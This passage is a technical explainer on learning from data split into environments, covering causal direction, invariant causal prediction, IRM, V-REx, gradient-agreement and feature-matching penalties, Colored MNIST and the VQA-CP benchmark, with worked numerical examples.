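A case with two variables shows what a single pool of data can leave open. Suppose that $X$ causes $Y$:

$$X \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,1), \qquad Y \leftarrow 0.8X + \mathcal{N}(0,\,0.36),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(0,v)$ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance $v$. Or suppose that $Y$ causes $X$:

$$Y \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,1), \qquad X \leftarrow 0.8Y + \mathcal{N}(0,\,0.36).$$

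In both models, each variable has variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. These numbers completely determine a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, so the two models produce the same data distribution, and a larger sample does not help distinguish them.

Now suppose a second environment adds noise to $X$, raising the variance of $X$ to 4. The table shows what happens to the regression of $Y$ on $X$.

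| | If $X$ causes $Y$ | If $Y$ causes $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope in the first environment | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Slope in the second environment | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Slope in an equal pool of both | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Variance of $Y$ in the second environment | 2.92 | 1 |

The causal direction is obvious when the environments are kept separate, but a linear model in either direction can reproduce the pooled variances and covariance. The pooled slope of 0.32 holds in neither environment, and its value alone does not reveal that it is a compromise between their slopes.

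Schölkopf and colleagues point out that if the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, the model generally fits the data in only one causal direction, and that a linear function with Gaussian noise is among the exceptions. The pooled data in the table are a mixture of two Gaussians, not a single one, so their distribution may still contain some evidence of the direction. But such evidence depends on assumptions about the form of the equations. If the noise can enter in any way, two-variable models are so flexible that a single pooled dataset can't determine the direction.

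*Causal de Finetti* (2022) gives a general theoretical basis for the advantage of grouped data. A sequence of examples is *exchangeable* if reordering it doesn't change its probability. I.i.d. data are exchangeable, but so are data from the patients of a single hospital whose peculiarities are unknown, because the patients' order doesn't matter even though they share those peculiarities. The paper's theorem covers exchangeable data that satisfy certain conditional independences. As *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) restates it, such data have two statistically independent hidden quantities, one that governs how the cause is distributed and another that governs how the effect responds to it.

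This gives a test that needs only pairs of patients from the same hospital, if the two hidden quantities vary independently from hospital to hospital. If $X$ causes $Y$, then once the first patient's $X$ is known, the second patient's $X$ adds no information about the first patient's $Y$, because it is informative only about how $X$ is distributed there. If $Y$ causes $X$, the second patient's $X$ does help, because it is a clue to how common each value of $Y$ is in that hospital. Nobody can form these pairs without the hospital column. However, the theorem is about what can in principle be inferred from the data, and a network trained on grouped data may not learn the causal direction.

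### A worked example with a cause and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues show the consequences for prediction in three equations. Let $s$ be a variance that differs between environments:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,s), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,s), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$, its cause, and $X_2$, its effect. Each is a noisy guide to $Y$. The cause misses it by noise of variance $s$ and the effect by noise of variance 1. Least squares weights each guide in inverse proportion to its noise, which gives

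$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{s+1}X_1 + \frac{s}{s+1}X_2.$$

Both weights depend on $s$, as does the weight in a regression on $X_2$ alone, which is $s/(s+\tfrac12)$. Only the regression on $X_1$ alone has the same weight, 1, for every $s$.

Suppose the training data come in equal parts from an environment with $s=10$ and one with $s=20$. The variances and covariances in the pool are averages of those in the two environments, so pooled least squares behaves as if $s$ were 15 and gives weights of 1/16 and 15/16. As these add up to 1, $X_1$ cancels out of the prediction error, which leaves 1/16 of the noise in $Y$ and 15/16 of the noise in $X_2$. The mean squared error in an environment with variance $s$ is therefore

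$$\frac{s+225}{256}.$$

The invariant rule $\hat{Y}=X_1$ predicts none of the noise in $Y$, so its error is $s$. The last row of the table changes the sign of $Y$ in the effect's equation, giving $X_2 \leftarrow -Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$, and the pooled rule's error is then $(1861s+225)/256$.

| Test environment | Pooled rule | Invariant rule | Best rule for that environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s=10$ | 0.92 | 10 | 0.91 |
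| $s=20$ | 0.96 | 20 | 0.95 |
| $s=0.1$ | 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| $s=10$, effect reversed | 74 | 10 | 0.91 |

In the environments it was trained on, the pooled rule is almost as good as any rule can be, and the invariant rule's error is more than ten times as large. The pooled rule is therefore the better choice for anyone who expects more data of the same kind. When the effect's equation is reversed, the pooled rule's error rises to 74, while the invariant rule's stays at 10. The third row shows a less dramatic but perhaps more realistic case. No equation changes its form, but the pooled rule still has a larger error than the invariant rule because $X_1$ has become a much better predictor than it was in training.

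If all test data had $s=10$ and a share $q$ of them had the reversed effect, the two rules would have the same average error at $q=1/8$, and pooling would do better on average if reversals were rarer. The argument for invariance is strongest for people who care about the worst environment, or who have no idea how often the world will change. It is even weaker under a milder change. If only the noise in $X_2$ grows, the noise variance has to exceed 11 before the invariant rule does better at $s=10$.

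Keeping the environments separate is not enough if the training objective still rewards only low error. Minimising the larger of the two training errors instead of their average gives weights of 1/21 and 20/21 here, because the error at $s=20$ is always the larger. These weights rely on the effect even more than the pooled weights do. Arjovsky and colleagues proved, under technical conditions, that minimising the worst training error amounts to minimising some weighted average of the errors. Another common approach is to look for features with the same distribution in every environment, but this would reject $X_1$, whose variance doubles from one environment to the other.

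What has to stay the same is the relation between the features and the label. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, writes the condition as

$$Y \perp E \mid \phi(X),$$

where $\phi(X)$ stands for the features a predictor uses and $E$ for the environment. Given the features, knowing the source should add nothing about the label. In the three-equation example a weaker version holds: the expected value of $Y$ given $X_1$ is always $X_1$, but the scatter around it grows with $s$. Lopez-Paz also has an example from text. Repeating in a training corpus that Berlin is the capital of France makes the claim more probable to a language model, though a reader who noticed that it came from a single large source, and that every other source contradicted it, would dismiss it.

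A source label can also be used to model what varies between sources, rather than to discard it. Suppose $Y$ rises by 1 for each unit of $X$ at two hospitals, but the second hospital's patients have an average $X$ that is higher by 4 and an average $Y$ that is lower by 4. If $X$ has a variance of 1 within each hospital, pooling the two equally gives a slope of −0.6, which has the wrong sign for both. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) use it in *Context-Adaptive Inference* to argue that outcomes alone cannot resolve differences between groups, so side information that distinguishes the groups is needed. As a remedy, they review methods that let a model's parameters depend on the context. This works well for a hospital about which something is known, because the model may benefit from local patterns that an invariant predictor would discard, but for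 an unfamiliar hospital there may be nothing to adapt to.

### Invariant causal prediction

The three-equation example starts with a known cause. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the argument round and used stability to search for causes. Their method takes a label $Y$, a list of candidate features, data from several environments and a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, say 5%. It then does the following:

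1. For every subset $S$ of the features, including the empty one, test whether a single regression of $Y$ on $S$, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of leftover errors, fits all environments. Reject $S$ if the test fails at level $\alpha$.
2. Report the features that belong to every subset that survived.

A small change to the earlier example shows why the method needs the second step. Suppose the noise in $Y$ has variance 1 everywhere and only the variance of $X_1$ changes, from 10 to 20.

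| Features used | Weights at 10 | Weights at 20 | Leftover variance at 10 and 20 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 11 and 21 | Rejected |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Kept |
| $X_2$ | 0.917 | 0.955 | 0.917 and 0.955 | Rejected |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | Kept |

The pair survives because nothing has disturbed the effect's equation. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018), which studies features of both kinds together, states the underlying condition that the environment must not act directly on the effect. Two subsets survive, and only $X_1$ belongs to both, so the method reports $X_1$. It leaves out $X_2$, even though the pair predicts twice as well in both environments, because these data can't show whether the pair's advantage would last.

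The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every reported feature belongs to the true set $S^*$ of direct causes:

$$P\big[\hat{S} \subseteq S^*\big] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee holds because the true set is invariant, so the test wrongly rejects it with probability at most $\alpha$. If it passes, the features common to all passing subsets must belong to it. The method is not guaranteed to find every cause, or any. With too few examples to distinguish 0.917 from 0.955, the subset $\{X_2\}$ would also pass. It shares no feature with $\{X_1\}$, so the method would report nothing.

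With only one environment, invariant causal prediction reports no causes, with high probability. The method reports only the features shared by every subset that looks invariant, and the empty subset is trivially invariant when there is nothing to compare across. A fully pooled dataset therefore contains no evidence about causes for this method, which is the most exact version of the objection to pooling. Peters and colleagues describe pooling as a trade-off between what the data can identify and statistical power. Merging two environments preserves the method's guarantee, because a mixture of valid environments is also valid, but it can make more subsets look invariant and so shorten the list of reported causes. In exchange, the merged environment has more examples.

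They also pool data. Once a subset has passed the test, they estimate its coefficients from all the data, since the relation is supposed to be the same in every environment and the larger sample gives narrower confidence intervals. A faster version of the method fits one regression per subset to the pooled data and uses the source labels only afterwards, to check whether the mean and variance of the errors differ between environments. The source labels are therefore needed for choosing features but not for fitting their weights.

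In linear Gaussian models, intervening separately on every variable except the label is enough to find all the label's causes. Two environments are also enough if the second disturbs the noise of every variable except the label at the same time. In some causal graphs, a single intervention on the right direct cause is enough. Intervening on an effect of the label only helps to rule out that effect as a cause, and intervening on an unrelated variable does not help.

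Peters and colleagues applied the idea to gene activity measured with and without other genes knocked out. For one gene, activity varied much more in the knock-out data than in the ordinary data. After accounting for the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer statistically significant, which made the second gene a plausible direct cause. However, failing to find a significant difference is weaker evidence than showing that the relationship between the two genes is stable.

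The guarantee depends on conditions that are hard to meet with photographs. The basic method assumes that no environment acts on the label directly and that no hidden variable influences both the label and its causes. Peters and colleagues sketch an extension that handles some hidden variables but needs much more computation. Even the basic version must test $2^p$ subsets of $p$ features, or about a million for 20 features, unless a preliminary selection shortens the list. Arjovsky and colleagues add that causes are rarely found among pixels, because causation happens between the objects photographed. They also object to requiring equal errors in every environment. In their original example the noise in $Y$ has variance $s$, so the test would reject even $\{X_1\}$. Their own method, invariant risk minimisation, requires only that the best classifier be the same in each environment, and it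 learns the features instead of choosing them from a list.

### Is an image the cause of its label?

Schölkopf and colleagues doubt that most classification problems fit the assumption made so far, that the inputs include causes of the label. They call a problem *causal* if the input causes the label and *anticausal* if the label causes the input. Their example of an anticausal problem is handwriting, where a person's intention to write a 7 guides the hand that produces the image. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) recalls the same observation, that many classifiers seemed to predict a cause from its effects.

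The causal direction determines which part of the problem should stay stable. In a causal problem, where inputs cause labels, the mechanism is $P(Y \mid X)$, which is what a classifier tries to learn. New conditions may bring different inputs, but if mechanisms are independent, there is no reason to expect the relation between inputs and labels to change. Pooling is then sound in principle, though Schölkopf and colleagues caution that a rule fitted to limited data may be poor where the training inputs were rare.

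In an anticausal problem the mechanism is $P(X \mid Y)$, and the classifier's target also depends on how common each label is:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(X)}.$$

Suppose an intended 7 is twice as likely as an intended 1 to produce a particular smudged digit. At an office where people write 7s and 1s equally often, the probability that the digit is a 7 is two thirds. At an office where 1s are four times as common as 7s, it is one third, so the best answer changes even though people form their digits the same way. A classifier trained on the pooled data learns the answer for the average office. Schölkopf and colleagues recommend modelling $P(X \mid Y)$ and then applying Bayes' rule with the right label frequencies. The label frequencies make little difference for clearly written digits, because the image leaves hardly any doubt.

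Schölkopf and colleagues tested a consequence of the causal–anticausal distinction on *semi-supervised learning*, which supplements labelled examples with unlabelled ones. Unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of $P(X)$. In a causal problem, $P(X)$ should contain no information about $P(Y \mid X)$, so the extra inputs shouldn't help, though they may in an anticausal problem. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) formalizes this argument. Schölkopf and colleagues sorted datasets from three published comparisons by causal direction. Extra inputs brought no significant gain on the single causal dataset in the first comparison or the three in the second, but they helped on several of the others. In the third comparison, which covered regression, errors fell on all seven anticausal datasets ($p=0.016$) but did not fall significantly on nine causal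 ones ($p=0.65$).

These results fit the theory, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar ones for language processing, but the evidence is thin. Schölkopf and colleagues call their sorting subjective, there are few causal datasets, and finding no effect in nine datasets may only mean that the effect is small. The experiment supports the idea that causes and mechanisms carry separate information, but it does not test the further claim about shifting conditions, because it involves no change of environment.

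Arjovsky and colleagues present the opposing view through a character in the imaginary conversation that closes their paper. He argues that most supervised problems, including image classification, are causal. People label photographs by looking at them, and a network that predicts the labels is imitating that process. If annotators nearly always agree and work in the same way everywhere, $P(Y \mid X)$ hardly varies. His companion concludes that ERM has a good chance of succeeding, which would explain why it works so well.

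That is a surprising concession in a paper against pooling, and it is hard to reconcile with the paper's own example of cows. Annotators would call a cow on a beach a cow in any country, so the relation between the whole picture and the label is the same in every environment, while the relation between the background alone and the label varies. On the causal reading, then, the pool gives the network the right target, but the network misses it because pictures of cows on beaches are rare or absent and because gradient descent prefers simple rules. The remedy might be a pool with more variety, or better training on it. The characters accept that when some rule makes no errors in any environment, ERM could find an invariant predictor, given data from a great many environments. Keeping environments separate could still help to find one with fewer.

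The two sides partly mean different things by "label". A digit's label can be the digit the writer intended or the one a reader saw. For other data, the records show which kind of label was used. If radiologists assigned the labels by looking at the X-rays, the problem is causal in the annotators' sense, though the relation between image and label will still shift if two hospitals instruct their radiologists differently. If the labels come from biopsies, as in an example from the same conversation, the tumour existed before the image and affected how it looked.

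For biopsy labels, the advice to use only direct causes doesn't help, because the image contains none, and a predictor restricted to them could only guess how common tumours are. But an effect of the label can also be a stable predictor. If a tumour looks the same on every hospital's scans and is equally common everywhere, the relation between its appearance and the label won't change, whereas a mark that one hospital adds to its cancer patients' scans predicts the label only at that hospital. If only the frequency of tumours differs, their appearance can remain useful, but the predicted probabilities need correcting for each hospital. Pooled training data without a hospital column doesn't show how much that frequency varies.

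## How is a network trained on separate environments?

Invariant causal prediction selects from a given list of features, whereas an image network has to learn its features from pixels. Source labels can therefore help such a network only if they influence its training. Methods that use the labels this way keep the usual networks and optimisers but compute the loss separately in each environment and discourage some kind of difference between environments. They differ in what they require to be equal across environments, and therefore in what they assume will stay the same at the next hospital.

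### One classifier for every environment

A network consists of a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, the last layer, which turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues call the combination $w \circ \Phi$ an *invariant predictor* if $w$ is the best possible classifier on top of $\Phi$ in every environment at once. Suppose each hospital retrained only the last layer on its own patients. With an invariant predictor, none of them could improve on the shared layer. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) looks for the most accurate predictor of this kind:

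$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

For squared error and cross-entropy, the best classifier predicts the expected label given the features. The constraint therefore means that $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h]$ is the same in every environment where the feature value $h$ occurs. IRM assumes that this relation also holds in new environments, though the amount of noise in the label and the frequency of each feature value may change.

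The problem is hard to optimise because it has two levels. Checking a single candidate $\Phi$ requires finding the best classifier in each environment, and after even a small change to $\Phi$, they must all be found again. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty that gradient descent can minimise.

### From the constraint to IRMv1

The squared distance between the shared classifier and the best classifier for each environment doesn't work as a penalty, because it can grow as the representation approaches the invariant solution. In the example with a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$ of the label, let the representation be $(X_1, cX_2)$, where $c$ controls how much of the effect gets through, and let the classifier be $w=(1,0)$. The invariant solution is $c=0$. In an environment with variance $s$, the best classifier has weights $\frac{1}{s+1}$ and $\frac{s}{(s+1)c}$,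 and the second grows without limit as $c$ shrinks. The table gives the penalty for $s=10$, next to the alternative that Arjovsky and colleagues adopted.

| $c$ | Squared distance to the best classifier | Squared violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance rises steeply on the way to the right answer and drops to zero only on arrival, so gradient descent would move away from it. The *normal equations* are the conditions that least-squares weights satisfy when they are optimal:

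$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)^\top \Phi(X^e)\big]\,w = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)^\top Y^e\big].$$

The difference between the two sides is half the gradient of the squared error with respect to $w$. This difference is zero when $w$ is optimal, and its square goes smoothly to zero as $c$ does.

A network can shrink this penalty without becoming more invariant. If it halves all its features and doubles the classifier's weights, its predictions stay the same but the violation gets smaller. Repeating this brings the penalty as close to zero as one likes. Arjovsky and colleagues prevented this by fixing $w$ and training only $\Phi$. In principle, this doesn't restrict the predictors the network can represent, since the representation can absorb any invertible change to the classifier.

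They then showed that the fixed classifier can be a single number. For linear predictors with convex risks, a weight vector $v$ is an invariant predictor for some choice of representation exactly when

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e.$$

In other words, no environment's risk would fall if one made the whole predictor slightly larger or slightly smaller. The practical method, IRMv1, therefore treats the entire network as $\Phi$, multiplies its output by a dummy classifier $w=1.0$, and penalises the squared gradient with respect to that number:

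$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the penalty mostly measures whether the network is overconfident or underconfident in each environment. If its scores are too extreme for one hospital and not extreme enough for another, the best multiplier is below 1 at the first and above 1 at the second, and both hospitals add to the penalty.

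IRMv1 checks much less than IRM requires, because a network can pass the rescaling test and still have a different relation between score and label in each environment. A network that outputs zero for every input has no penalty, since rescaling zero leaves it unchanged, but the ordinary loss term rules that network out. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether other non-invariant predictors could satisfy both terms, and later theoretical work found cases in which IRM fails.

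### The training loop

One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random batch from each environment separately.
2. Run each batch through the same network, multiply the outputs by the dummy classifier, and compute the losses.
3. Split each environment's losses into two halves. Take the derivative of each half's mean loss with respect to the dummy, and multiply the two derivatives together.
4. Add up the mean losses of all environments, plus $\lambda$ times the products from step 3, and update the network's weights. The dummy stays at 1.0.

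Step 3 uses two halves because a derivative from a small batch is noisy. Squaring one noisy derivative gives a result that is too large on average, by the variance of the noise. Multiplying the derivatives from two independent halves avoids this bias because their noise cancels out on average. The method takes more computation than ordinary training because it differentiates a quantity that is itself a derivative.

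With $\lambda=0$, the objective is a sum of risks in which every environment counts equally, regardless of its size. A larger $\lambda$ gives invariance more weight relative to accuracy. The short demonstration program that Arjovsky and colleagues published gives the penalty 100,000 times the weight of the loss.

Krueger and colleagues (2020) report in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that the timing of the penalty matters as much as its size. They got the best results by training with a weak penalty for about 100 epochs and then raising it abruptly. If the penalty is raised too early, the network has no useful features yet and settles on a constant prediction. If it is raised too late, the network has already memorised the training set, so all losses are near zero and the penalty is too, even though the network still uses the spurious feature. They suggest raising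 the penalty when ordinary overfitting begins, which engineers can detect without test data. They derived this rule from runs on a single artificial dataset and say it needs testing on others.

### Equal risks

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a simpler penalty. *Variance risk extrapolation* (V-REx) compares the risks themselves:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(\theta) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(\theta), \dots, R^m(\theta)\big),$$

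where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty. The reasoning is that a predictor whose risk changes between two training environments will probably change more if the same shift continues. Suppose one predictor has risks of 0.2 and 0.4 and another has 0.45 in both environments. With $\beta$ above 30, V-REx prefers the second predictor although it is worse in both places. Minimising the worst training risk, as in the method known as Group DRO, would select the first.

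V-REx assumes that the right predictor has the same average loss in every environment, so the label has to be equally noisy in all of them. The cause-and-effect example violates this assumption because the noise variance $s$ differs between its two training environments. The table compares predicting $Y$ from its cause alone with predicting it from its effect alone.

| Rule | Risk at $s=10$ and $s=20$ | IRMv1 penalty in each environment | Variance of the risks |
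|---|---|---|---|
| $\hat Y = X_1$ (cause) | 10 and 20 | 0 and 0 | 25 |
| $\hat Y = X_2$ (effect) | 1 and 1 | 4 and 4 | 0 |

The two penalties select different rules. $\hat Y = X_2$ is the only linear rule with equal risks across environments, and its risk is low, so V-REx selects it for any $\beta$ large enough to matter. If the effect's equation changes sign, the error at $s=10$ rises from 1 to 81. Krueger and colleagues describe this weakness themselves. In one of their simulations with varying label noise, the mean squared error of the estimated weights on the label's effects was 0.10 for IRM and 19 for V-REx.

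The theory is more favourable to V-REx where the noise is constant. Krueger and colleagues proved that, in a linear model, a predictor with equal risks across environments must have the causal weights if each feature has undergone three different interventions and the label's equation has not been disturbed. Unlike IRM, V-REx also responds when only the mix of inputs changes. If a network does badly in an environment full of unusual inputs, V-REx pushes it to use more of its capacity there. But V-REx doesn't distinguish an environment that the network fits poorly from one that is noisier, and if the environment is noisier, the penalty may only make predictions in the other environments worse. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) objected that V-REx lacked a theoretical justification, and proposed a slightly different penalty and a rule for choosing its weight.

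Damien Teney and colleagues, in "Unshuffling Data", penalised the variance of the classifiers' weights instead.

### Gradients that agree

Differences between environments also show up in the gradients during training. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) also uses the example of a chess book with red arrows, but adds a second book with handwritten solutions. A network trained on both can follow the arrows in one and the handwriting in the other. This "patchwork" solves every puzzle in the two books but none in a third. When an optimiser averages gradients, a strong signal from either book is enough to change a weight. Parascandolo and colleagues compare this to a logical OR and propose using an AND instead.

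Their *AND-mask* looks at one parameter $\theta_j$ at a time and counts in how many of the $d$ environments the gradient has the same sign. It multiplies the average gradient by

$$m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Big|\sum_{e} \mathrm{sign}\big(\partial R^e / \partial \theta_j\big)\Big| \ge \tau d, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With ten environments and $\tau=0.8$, a parameter moves only if the gradients from at least nine of them point in the same direction. With $\tau=0$, the method is ordinary averaging. The method assumes that all environments share one function from inputs to labels, and that learning it requires moving each parameter in the same direction in every environment.

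Parascandolo and colleagues tested the AND-mask on artificial data. Two intertwined spirals determined the label in every environment, but an easy shortcut also separated the classes, and this shortcut differed between environments. When the environments were pooled, the shortcuts combined into a simple linear boundary that fitted all the training data, but in the test data the shortcuts were random. Networks with standard regularisers such as dropout and weight decay failed to generalise, and IRM also did worse than the AND-mask, which was the only method to reach perfect test accuracy.

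In another experiment, every CIFAR-10 photograph was its own environment. With random labels, an ordinary network memorised the training set, but even a slightly higher threshold for gradient agreement soon prevented this. With the true labels, both versions learned normally. This suggests that requiring gradients to agree can help prevent memorisation even without source labels. It is less clear that it would help against a common shortcut, since most pictures of cows on grass would produce gradients that favour grass.

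The threshold is hard to choose. *SAND-mask* (2021), which proposes a modified mask, describes a trade-off between requiring strict agreement and avoiding "dead zones", where the mask blocks updates and training stalls. Parascandolo and colleagues themselves say the AND-mask is unlikely to be practical for all applications.

*Fishr* (2021) compares how widely the gradients of single examples scatter within each environment. Let $v_e$ be the list of these variances in environment $e$, with one entry per weight of the last layer, and let $\bar v$ be the average list. Up to a constant, the penalty is

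$$\lambda \sum_{e} \| v_e - \bar v \|^2.$$

The Fishr method ignores the gradients in the earlier layers. It assumes that the right predictor's gradients have the same variance in every environment. An example's gradient depends on both its error and its features, so *Fishr* describes the method as a version of V-REx that adapts to the features.

### Matching the features instead

An older family of methods makes the features look alike in every environment. *CORAL*, short for correlation alignment, penalises differences between the covariance matrices $C_e$ of the features, for example through

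$$\lambda \sum_{e<e'} \| C_e - C_{e'} \|_F^2,$$

where the subscript $F$ means that one squares and adds up all the entries. *Adversarial training* uses a second classifier $g$, which tries to identify the environment from the features, while the representation learns to make this impossible:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \max_{g}\; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) - \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{env}}(g \circ \Phi).$$

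Here $L_{\mathrm{env}}$ is the second classifier's loss. If that classifier can do no better than guess, the features have the same distribution in every environment. These methods therefore make $P(\Phi(X))$ the same across environments, whereas IRM does this for the expected label given $\Phi(X)$, and neither condition implies the other.

Matching feature distributions can cause errors when the environments really differ, for example in how common a disease is. Suppose half the patients at one hospital have the disease and 90% of those at another do. A perfect classifier for the first hospital predicts the disease half the time. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, it must also predict the disease half the time at the second, so it can be right for at most 60% of the patients there. Arjovsky and colleagues, who give this example without the hospitals, put the limit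 at 20%, which appears to be a slip. Either way, a classifier trained at the first hospital without matching might have worked at both.

One can instead match the features separately for each label, so that $P(\Phi(X) \mid Y)$ stays the same across environments. This allows disease rates to differ, but it fails if the disease takes different forms. For example, if severe cases are more common at one hospital, the method would reject a feature that measures severity because its distribution differs, even if its relation to the label is the same at both hospitals.

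The reverse error occurs too. In the spiral experiment, adversarial training failed because the network could build features from the shortcuts alone that looked the same in every environment. A well-known error bound explains some of the appeal of matching:

$$\text{target error} \le \text{source error} + \text{distance between feature distributions} + \lambda^*,$$

where $\lambda^*$ is the combined error, on both environments, of the best single classifier for those features. Matching reduces the distance, but as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, $\lambda^*$ also depends on the features and may grow in the process.

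### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on a version of MNIST in which colour is a better guide to the label than the digit's shape. They built it as follows:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. Flip 25% of these labels at random. The results are the final labels, so even a perfect reader of digits can't be right more than 75% of the time.
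3. Colour each digit red or green according to its final label, with exceptions. Colour agrees with the label for 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

When the training environments are pooled in equal parts, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and the digit 75%, so a network trained only on the pooled data can predict more accurately from colour than from the digit.

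The separate environments show that the label's link with colour varies while its link with the digit stays the same. A classifier that uses only colour, with the 85% confidence that suits the pool, is overconfident in one environment and underconfident in the other. The derivative of its risk with respect to the dummy is +0.087 in the first and −0.087 in the second, so the two squared gradients add up to 0.015. For a classifier that uses only the digit, with 75% confidence, the derivative is zero in both environments. But its cross-entropy, summed over the two environments, is 1.12, compared with 0.85 for the colour classifier. The IRMv1 objective is therefore lower for the digit classifier only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 19, and the V-REx objective only if $\beta$ exceeds about 37.

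The table gives average results for small fully connected networks. The figures for V-REx and for minimising the larger training risk come from Krueger and colleagues.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM on the pooled data | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Minimising the larger training risk | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
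| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

No rule based on colour and digit can exceed 85% on the training data, so the ERM network must also have memorised some of the flipped labels. IRM's training accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was almost 50 points higher. The IRM network was given only the division into environments, with no indication that colour was the problem, yet it came within about six points of a network trained without colour. The gap between its training and test accuracy suggests that it still used colour a little. Arjovsky and colleagues found that its invariance was imperfect for the most extreme scores, where there were few examples.

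The experiment shows that variation in a feature's correlation with the label can be enough for a network to give up that feature, even when it is the more predictive of two. It is weaker evidence about practical problems, because its design removes most of the difficulties. Label noise is the same in every environment, as V-REx requires. The labels and the digits are equally common everywhere, so matching features separately for each label could in principle solve the task just as well, as Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge. The test also reverses the correlation almost completely. If colour had agreed with the label for 80% of the test images, the rule that follows colour would have beaten every rule that ignores it.

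Some methods that use the environments would also fail. Colour usually agrees with the label in both training environments, so both gradients initially increase the weight on colour. For a logistic classifier with one weight for colour and one for the digit, the AND-mask lets both weights grow until the two environments' gradients differ in sign, which leaves about 1.3 on colour and 0.9 on the digit. Colour still determines every prediction, and the test accuracy is 10%. The mask is suited to shortcuts that exist in only some environments, but here the shortcut exists in both and varies only in strength.

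The choice of settings is another reason for caution. Krueger and colleagues used the settings of Arjovsky and colleagues for their own penalties, and a caption notes that some of the reported results came from tuning on the test set. Such tuning is a serious advantage in this task, because a network that learned the reverse of the training link between colour and label would score 90% in the test. Krueger and colleagues also made the task harder by varying how common certain classes, digits or shades were in each environment, and tried 340 random settings for each variant. When the imbalance was strong, IRM never beat chance, and V-REx beat it in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials, depending on what varied. Even the better method would usually have failed for someone who couldn't check the test environment.

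## What happened when a question-answering dataset was split into environments?

Colored MNIST has two classes and one planted shortcut. In *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2021) tried separate environments on a messier problem, answering questions about photographs. The shortcuts there come from the habits of the people who wrote the questions. In the abstract of the first version, in 2020, they wrote that mixing and shuffling training examples is not an optimal practice. In the published version, they wrote only that it "may not be optimal" and added "in Visual Question Answering" to the title.

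### Answering without looking

In *visual question answering* (VQA), a network answers a question about a photograph, such as "What sport is being played?" Most systems treat this as classification and choose from a fixed list of answers. Teney and colleagues used a list of about 2,000 in their experiments.

A network can often guess the answer from the question alone. In VQA v1, the first large dataset of questions about photographs, "tennis" is correct for 41% of the questions that begin with "What sport is", according to *Robust Visual Question Answering* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023). A network that has learned this *language bias* can ignore the photograph and still do well. The next version, VQA v2, was intended to weaken the bias by adding, for almost every question, a similar photograph with a different answer.

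Much of the bias survived. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, trained a network that saw only the questions, and it scored 43% on VQA v2. Two well-known networks that also saw the photographs scored 52% and 60%. An ordinary test can't penalise guessing of this kind, because the test questions have the same habits as the training questions. Agrawal and colleagues therefore rearranged the data into a new version, VQA-CP, short for "changing priors":

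1. Merge the training and validation questions.
2. Group them by question type (the first few words, such as "What color is the") and answer. White dogs and white plates go into one group, black dogs into another.
3. Assign each whole group to either the training set or the test set, so that no combination of type and answer occurs in both, while making sure that the training set covers nearly all the words in the test questions.

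As a result, "tennis" is the most common answer to "What sport" questions in the training set, and "skiing" is the most common in the test set. On the VQA-CP version of VQA v2, accuracy fell from 43% to 16% for the network that saw only questions, and from 52% to 25% and from 60% to 36% for the other two. Both parts use the same kind of photographs, so VQA-CP tests for one spurious correlation, the link between question type and answer.

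### One classifier per environment

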